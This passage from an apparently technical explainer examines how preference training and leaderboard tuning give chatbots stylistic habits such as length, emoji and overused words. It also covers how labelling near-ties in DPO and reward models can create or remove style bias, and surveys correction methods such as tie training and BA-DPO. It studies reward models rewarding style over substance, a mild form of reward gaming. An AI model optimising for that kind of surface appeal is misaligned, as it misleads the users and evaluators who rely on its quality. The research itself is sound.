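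The operators also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Correcting for length and formatting moved the model from 2nd to 5th place. It also dropped in rank when Arena's regression, described earlier, included tone and emoji. The public version of Maverick ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard.

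The correction therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference in rank between the two versions. The rest could reflect better content, or aspects of style that the correction omits. Ranks are a rough guide, because many models on the leaderboard have similar scores.

Meta has said little about how it made the experimental version. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company tries out all kinds of custom variants and that this one, optimized for chat, also did well on the leaderboard. Meta did not say whether it had trained the model on Arena votes or with a reward model that favored the same style. The case shows that a developer tuned a model for human preference and that the model did well with voters, but it doesn't show how the tuning led to that result.

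Choosing among finished models can have a similar effect to training. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on Arena before the Llama 4 release. Choosing the highest-scoring variant would be best-of-N selection applied to models instead of answers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models are also ranked on the leaderboard.

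Arena replied that testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points to a score after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears with new votes. Eleven points correspond to winning 51.6% of comparisons against an equal opponent. But that estimate covers only the chance that one of many equally strong variants scores well by luck. If the variants differ in style and voters tend to prefer one style, the leading variant will keep its lead as votes accumulate. Arena attributes any substantial gain to real improvements in the model, which is right only to the extent that votes measure quality.

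Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, requires developers who list a model before its release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Developers may still test several variants anonymously.

### Do raters prefer the words that chatbots overuse?

Chatbots also overuse particular words, such as "delve" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested in two ways whether preference training causes this. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The Base version had no preference training, while the Instruct version had gone through DPO. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the Base model's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct model's. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly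 more than the Base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the original abstracts.

The Instruct version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of preference training. Juzek and Ward's second test bears more directly on tie-breaking. They had the Instruct model write many short abstracts from the same keywords, then paired the abstracts that had the largest number of overused words with abstracts of similar length that had the fewest. This gave them 30 pairs designed to be near-ties. They left out "delve" and 20 other notorious words because readers had begun to react against them. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South.

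In the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward's regression, which accounts for the same people repeatedly judging the same 30 pairs, also estimates 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, compared with three if every rating were independent. Juzek and Ward report very high significance for this estimate because they compare it with zero rather than 50%, so the evidence for a shared preference is weaker than their reported significance suggests.

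Participants chose the version with more overused words 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference after the experiment and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to readers.

Even if the preference is real, training would have to amplify it strongly to explain the Instruct model's vocabulary. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.10. Under the reweighting formula from the previous section, optimisation at η = 10 would multiply the odds of the preferred version by 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. The bonus also covers a whole group of words, so any one word's share would be smaller. Harder optimisation or several rounds of training could explain the difference, but so could a cause other than raters' preferences.

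### Which stage of training adds the habit?

Supervised fine-tuning is one such cause. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, then followed several open models through their training. During supervised fine-tuning, the share of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54%. In every training pipeline with intermediate versions, this stage produced the largest move towards the other models' answers. Part of the change comes from a base model learning to answer questions, and agreeing on single words is not the same as overusing them in prose. But the result makes it unlikely that preference training alone explains why chatbots choose the same words.

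Later training does not reliably remove habits that fine-tuning adds. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits from fine-tuning data through the later stages of Tulu 3. Some grew and others shrank, with no clear pattern, but they generally did not disappear. A habit that enters through fine-tuning could still have begun as a preference, because the example answers may come from models that have already had preference training, as happened in the goblin loop.

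Researchers have also proposed causes that precede both stages. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models' em dashes come from training on text formatted in Markdown, a simple markup language. It also discusses whether they come from the amount of 19th-century literature in the training data or from raters rewarding prose that "sounds smart". Such a rater preference could settle near-ties, but it doesn't explain why em dashes persist more than semicolons when models are told to avoid formatting. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) considers preference training the probable main source of the "Not X. Y" construction, but acknowledges that this is an inference because its measurements don't compare models before and after that training.

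The overuse also appears in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news text continued by GPT-4.1 with human writing. According to the summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. The summary attributes this to preference training on mostly English data, with the favorite English words carrying over in translation. English-heavy fine-tuning data could have the same effect.

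### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete study of a single construction, the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts, though the human figure is based on only 38 occurrences. Of 307 uses by the models, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, for example because nobody had suggested X, compared with 33.3% of 33 human uses.

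To test reward models, the researchers changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", which alters only the order. Among pairs where a language model had given both versions the same quality scores, three of the five reward models still preferred the original order in 73 to 78% of the comparisons that had a winner. Across all the unnecessary uses of the construction, a fourth model had a weaker preference for the original order and the fifth preferred "Y, not X". Two AI judges also favored the construction, about equally whether or not the context called for it.

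Preference data show a smaller lean. Chosen answers contained the construction 14.7% more often than rejected answers in the Tulu 3 data and 26.5% more often in the OLMo 2 data. When only one answer in a pair contained it, that answer was therefore chosen at least 53% of the time in Tulu 3 and 56% in OLMo 2. Ai2's Tulu mixture includes many pairs labelled by GPT-4o, so at least some of this lean may come from an AI judge.

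The construction became more common during supervised fine-tuning in all five open model families that Peng and colleagues examined, and again during DPO in the two families with a DPO version. But ten of the twelve open models used it at most about half as often as the human texts did, so their training produced the expected increase but not the overuse found in commercial models.

Peng and colleagues note that these comparisons cannot establish what caused the increase. They propose training models from the same starting point on the same prompts, adding the construction to the preference pairs for some models and removing it for others, and repeating each run with different random seeds. If the construction spread only when the chosen answers contained it, the preference data would be the cause.

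## What happens if near-ties are dropped, recorded as ties or labelled at random?

If systematic tie-breaking teaches reward models to prefer a style, handling near-ties differently should change that preference. Developers can drop near-ties, give them less weight, record them as ties, or label them at random. Researchers have tried all four, but mostly to improve accuracy rather than to find the source of the style preference.

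### Dropping near-ties

When Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, it discarded pairs of similar answers and kept those in which the chosen answer was labelled "significantly better" or "better", according to its 2024 report. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) quote the report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

The effect of dropping ties on the style weight should depend on how raters use style. In the earlier example with 70% exact ties, where raters followed Tversky's rule, dropping the ties would lower the style weight from 0.535 to zero. But if style adds 0.62 to the value of every answer, raters show the same preference in the clear pairs, and the weight stays at 0.62. Dropping ties could therefore show which rule raters follow.

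Results from one dataset of human judgments suggest that dropping declared ties is not enough to stop training from making answers longer. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) removed the ties from MultiPref, a public collection of human choices, and trained on the remaining 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO on these judgments lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens (33%) and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 68 tokens (22%). Some of the longer answers probably deserved to win, and annotators may have picked a winner in many near-ties instead of declaring a tie. There was no run that included the ties, so we can't tell how much they would have added to the lengthening.

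Another weakness of filtering by strength of preference is that style can affect how strongly a rater prefers an answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, style adds 0.62 to the perceived quality of one, and the rater perceives the gap with the random error that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Dropping every pair with a perceived gap below 1.1 in either direction removes 47% of pairs like this. The styled answer wins 72% of the rest, compared with 65% before filtering. The filter exaggerates differences in substance by about as much, so it does little to change the balance between style and substance.

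Automatic filters can make the problem worse. Qwen2's developers sampled several answers to each prompt and paired the one their reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. If five samples are equally good and each has a 20% chance of using a style that the reward model scores higher, 67% of prompts produce a mix of styled and plain answers. For each of those prompts, this method labels a styled answer the winner and a plain one the loser.

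Dropping near-ties also removes examples that could teach a model to treat equally good answers equally. Chen and colleagues tested this on machine translation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. A model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs in a new test set a preference probability near 0 or 1. These preferences went in both directions, so the average gap was close to zero. The study didn't check whether they followed style, but nothing in the training data had discouraged that.

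### Giving near-ties less influence

A margin is a milder option. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − M)

where M is large for strong preferences and small for weak ones, as in *Llama 2*. In the example with 70% ties, a margin of 1 on the clear pairs and none on the ties raises the substance weight from 2.31 to about 3.2 but leaves the style weight at about 0.535. Style then outweighs differences in substance up to 17% of a clear one, down from 23%. Between two equally good answers, the styled one keeps its full bonus, so a policy trained at the same optimisation pressure would still come to overuse the style.

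The measured benefit of margins is small. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that sets the margin from the answers' quality scores. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 76.8% with margins and 76.4% without.

Margins based on raters' judgments also require an extra annotation for every pair. To avoid this, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, calculate the margin from the reward model itself, as the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. They developed the method for chatbots that play characters, and report that it improved ranking accuracy by 13% over the ordinary loss. But if raters split evenly between two answers, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals the margin, so the more predictable answer scores higher. The method may therefore build in the preference for typical wording that Zhang and colleagues found in raters.

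### Models with a third outcome

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties more than half a century ago. Let d = r(A) − r(B). In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, raters declare a tie when the gap they perceive is below a threshold t:

P(A wins) = σ(d − t)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − t)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Davidson's model, from 1970, instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

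P(A wins) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν)

where ν sets how common ties are. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when t or ν is zero. Chen and colleagues choose t = log 3 and ν = 1, which make two equally good answers tie half of the time.

The models predict different effects on scores when developers ignore ties. The table shows the gap that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn under these settings for two answers with a true gap of 1.

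| Treatment of declared ties | If raters follow Rao-Kupper | If raters follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Make raters choose, and they toss a coin | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model, because the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the true gap between the two answers. Dropping them exaggerates every gap under the Rao-Kupper model.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive a general formula for the 0.77 in the table. They prove that forced choices shrink every gap, and that the reduction is at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), where θ = exp(t). When θ = 3, that limit is 0.51. Their correction enlarges the learned gaps again. On hh-rlhf, it raised the test accuracy of a very small model from 53.3% to as much as 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 56% of decisive comparisons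 according to one AI judge and 54% according to another.

The proof assumes that raters who see a tie choose at random. If they settle ties by style instead, the correction enlarges the style preference too. Suppose two equally good answers tie half of the time, and raters who must choose pick the styled one in 65% of those ties. The styled answer then wins 57.5% of all comparisons, which gives style a bonus of 0.30. The correction would raise this bonus to 0.40, as if it were an underestimate of a real difference in quality.

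### Training on recorded ties

Under both models, the loss for a recorded tie is lowest when the two answers have equal scores. A recorded tie between a bulleted answer and a plain one therefore counts against any bonus for bullets.

Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO and compared them with ordinary DPO. The table shows the results for new translation pairs at η = 10.

| Training | Average gap on clear pairs | Spread of gaps on tied pairs (standard deviation) |
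|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson DPO, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO shrank the gaps on both tied and clear pairs, so the spread on ties stayed large compared with the gap on clear pairs. The tie models reduced the spread on ties to well below that gap. They also translated and summarised about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the starting model. Ordinary DPO performed worse at nearly every distance from the starting model when its training data included tied pairs.

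Guo and colleagues got less consistent results with *TODO*, which also uses the Rao-Kupper formula. On Chatbot Arena data, including 17% ties raised *TODO*'s accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5% and lowered ordinary DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%. On UltraFeedback, including 20% ties lowered the accuracy of both methods, to 76.4% for *TODO* and 75.0% for DPO. With 1,500 test pairs, each UltraFeedback figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so these differences are barely distinguishable from chance.

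Liu and colleagues used two language models to identify ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in hh-rlhf. One labelled 847 pairs as ties and the other 3,553. Policies trained with the Rao-Kupper loss won more often against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data grew, and their advantage was clearest when the data contained only ties. That last comparison favours the Rao-Kupper loss, because ordinary DPO was trained on pairs whose winners were nearly arbitrary.

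These experiments measured accuracy and answer quality, not style. The effect of each treatment on style would depend on which pairs raters declare tied. In the Rao-Kupper model, raters judge by overall impression, which can include style. With a style bonus of 0.62 and equal substance, they declare a tie 47% of the time, choose the styled answer 38% and choose the plain one 15%. A reward model correctly fitted to these choices recovers the whole bonus. Recorded ties would reduce the reward model's preference for style more if raters judged substance separately, as in *PRIMEAPE*, where raters declared far more ties on truthfulness than on overall quality.

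### Balanced labels

Tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose, needs no new loss. It has three steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in style.
2. Choose each winner by coin toss, or include the pair twice with opposite labels.
3. Mix these pairs with the ordinary ones and train as usual.

Suppose the reward model scores one answer in a tied pair higher by 1 because of its style. A random label widens this gap with a pull of 0.27 if it favors the styled answer and narrows it with a pull of 0.73 if it favors the plain one, so on average it narrows the gap with a pull of 0.23. At a gap of zero, the two pulls are equal and cancel on average. Recording the pair as a tie also pulls the gap toward zero. At a gap of 1, that pull is 0.37 under the Rao-Kupper settings above and 0.12 under Davidson's.

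In the earlier formula for the style weight, ties with balanced labels add only to v₂, the average squared style difference, which appears in the denominator. If ordinary pairs make up a share s of the data, and R is the average squared style difference in the ties divided by that in the ordinary pairs, then

new style weight / old style weight ≤ s / (s + (1 − s)R)

This is the bound in Moya and colleagues' Corollary 6.3. When style and substance are uncorrelated in the ordinary pairs, the two sides of the bound are equal and the substance weight doesn't change.

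| Ordinary pairs in the data | Style weight left, R = 1 | Style weight left, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at most 90% | at most 64% |
| 75% | at most 75% | at most 37.5% |
| 50% | at most 50% | at most 17% |

Ties between answers that differ strongly in style are therefore much more useful than ties between near-duplicates. The bound relies on the straight-line approximation and assumes that all style features vary equally and independently. Moya and colleagues confirmed the bound in simulations with linear models.

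Whether near-ties create or remove a style preference depends on how they are labelled. In the earlier dataset, where half of the pairs were exact ties, labelling the styled answer as the winner in 55% of those ties was enough to produce a style weight of 0.11. Balancing the labels on those ties brings the weight back to zero. Moya and colleagues likewise warn that labelling ties in a single direction introduces bias.

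The next table compares what dropping and balancing would do to the dataset with 70% ties. In this table, additive raters add 0.62 for style in every comparison and 2.2 for a clear difference in substance.

| Treatment of the ties | Style weight, raters who follow Tversky's rule | Style weight, additive raters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the raters' labels | 0.535 | 0.62 |
| Drop the ties | 0 | 0.62 |
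| Balance the labels | 0 | 0.08 |

Balancing near-ties works for both kinds of rater, so it is a better remedy than dropping them. Dropping them is a better test of whether they contribute to the style preference, since if the style weight then falls, the near-ties were helping to cause it. Balancing can lower the weight even if the preference came from the clear pairs, because balanced ties penalise a style preference from any source.

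### Tests of tie training

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a small neural network whose inputs were a scrambled mixture of substance and style features. In the training data, better items usually had more of the style features, but the adversarial test reversed this relationship. With ordinary training, accuracy on this test was about 25%, so the network mostly preferred the worse item. Accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, as expected of an error that more data cannot remove. When ties made up a quarter of the data, they helped little in smaller training sets but raised accuracy to about 70% once the set reached 32,000 pairs.

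The network still relied on style after tie training. It was more accurate on pairs where style agreed with substance than on pairs where it didn't, but the gap shrank from about 70 percentage points to about 45.

A second test used a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose the better of two hotels based on price, distance and rating. Other details, such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees, were irrelevant but correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. The researchers trained the model with DPO and tested it with this correlation intact, removed and reversed. "Informative" ties are pairs of almost equally good hotels that differ as much as possible in the irrelevant details, while less informative ties differ less in them.

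| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties had more training data, because the ties were added to the full set of ordinary pairs. But extra ordinary pairs had not helped the small network, and the two kinds of tie gave different results with equal amounts of data. This difference also fits the formula, in which a larger R makes the remaining style weight smaller.

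With informative ties, accuracy was higher when the correlation was reversed than when there was none. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do equally well in both tests, provided the hotels are equally hard to compare. The difference may arise because the model still gave some details a positive weight and others a negative one. These weights would largely cancel when all the details moved together, but would add noise when each varied separately.

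In both experiments the researchers generated the data, so they knew exactly which options were equally good. The style features also became misleading because of clear pairs, not because of how raters broke ties. The results therefore show that balanced ties can remove a preference for irrelevant features, but they don't show that near-ties cause such preferences in real data. Moya and colleagues say that testing on natural preference data is an important next step.

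### Who decides that two answers are tied?

With real answers, someone has to judge whether two of them are equally good, and style may influence that judgment too. Suppose a judge values bullet points at 10% of a clear difference in substance. When this judge declares a tie between a bulleted answer and a plain one, the bulleted answer is likely to be slightly worse in substance. Balanced labels then push the reward model to value bullet points at 10% too. This would still be an improvement in the example with 70% ties, where the raters' labels had taught the model to value them at 23%.

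Tie training can therefore bring a reward model closer to a careful judge's standards, but not beyond them. It would help most where raters judge quickly and someone else can take more time to identify ties. It would not remove a preference that careful judges also have, such as for answers that merely look correct.

Even when a judge can compare answers carefully, declaring a near-tie is safer than picking the slightly better answer and training on that label. The pick would contain a little information about substance, which a random label discards. But style influences the choice most when two answers are nearly equal, so a small bias toward one style in the judge would bring the original problem back into the data. If the judge mistakenly declares a tie, balanced labels shrink the substance weight slightly but don't favor either style.

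A more basic complaint, which is true, is that tie training works only because it changes the data to weaken a misleading correlation. But developers don't have to know which correlation is misleading. Balanced labels penalise every style feature that differs within the tied pairs, including features nobody has thought of, whereas correcting the data feature by feature would require a list of those features.

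Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties systematically at scale as an open problem. Developers could use pairs that annotators have already declared tied, or have a language model change an answer's style but not its quality, then check the result. Moya and colleagues also suggest pairing answers from different prompts, which can differ in many style features at once.

Style that helps the reader, such as numbered steps in a recipe, needs separate treatment. If two answers differ only in that kind of style, a judge who compares only the facts would call them a tie, and training on that tie would remove a preference that the reward model ought to have.

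### Corrections for named features

Other methods correct one known feature at a time. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models further training on counterfactual pairs designed to counter their biases. After this training, the models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%.

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. To find the direction in its representations that corresponds to length, they subtract the average representation of short correct answers from that of padded ones and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then replace each answer's representation h with

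h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. Where the score is a weighted sum of h, this is the same as removing p from the weights of the final layer.

The method reduced the effect of padding both in the older model, which rewarded it, and in the newer ones, which penalised it. It also reduced the penalty on hedging. After the correction, the reward models tended to favour direct wording where they had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where they had not. The method did not work well for agreement with the user or for the styles of particular language models, which a single direction does not capture.

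Simple length penalties tend to reduce one kind of error but increase another. Shinoda and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward per character. With the FsfairX reward model, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the shorter answer was better, but fell from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where the longer answer was better. A more elaborate length correction raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the Easy split from 88.4% to 59.6%. The corrected model was more accurate when the wrong answer had the richer style, so the correction had reversed the preference for richer style.

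Their own method avoids this trade-off by changing less. It finds the neurons, less than 2% of the total, whose activity correlates most strongly with five style features, and fixes each at its median value. Accuracy on Hard rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other, so most of the preference for style remained on this test.

*BA-DPO* takes a different approach and adds the raters' bias to the preference formula:

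P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ × (δ(A) − δ(B)))

Here δ is 1 if an answer has the named feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the raters' preference for that feature. Training estimates θ together with the policy. If raters choose the styled answer in 65% of exact ties, a θ of 0.62 explains their choices, so the policy doesn't need to favor the style.

A θ of zero and a genuine reward of 0.62 for the style would explain the same choices equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable. Labels can show how raters' biases differ, but not whether a preference all raters share is a bias or a response to quality. By default, their method treats the shared preference as bias and keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. They call this default a normative choice.

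The first test of *BA-DPO* planted a bias by adding signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulating annotators who preferred certain kinds of names. The starting model signed with a woman's name about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96%, while *BA-DPO* kept it at 49 to 55%. Across both planted biases and both main models, *BA-DPO* removed 81 to 95% of the shift that DPO caused.

With MultiPref's real annotators, the method removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. A competing method, R-DPO, which builds a length penalty into DPO, removed 77 to 89% of it at a reduced strength, but the policy's implicit reward then favoured the shorter answer. At R-DPO's published strength, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO and 58% in the starting model. Ferrara and colleagues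 conclude that DPO's pressure on length had moved to formatting. Their own method similarly leaves in the policy any bias that nobody specifies. When they corrected for only one of the two planted name preferences, the method removed only part of that preference and left the other in place.
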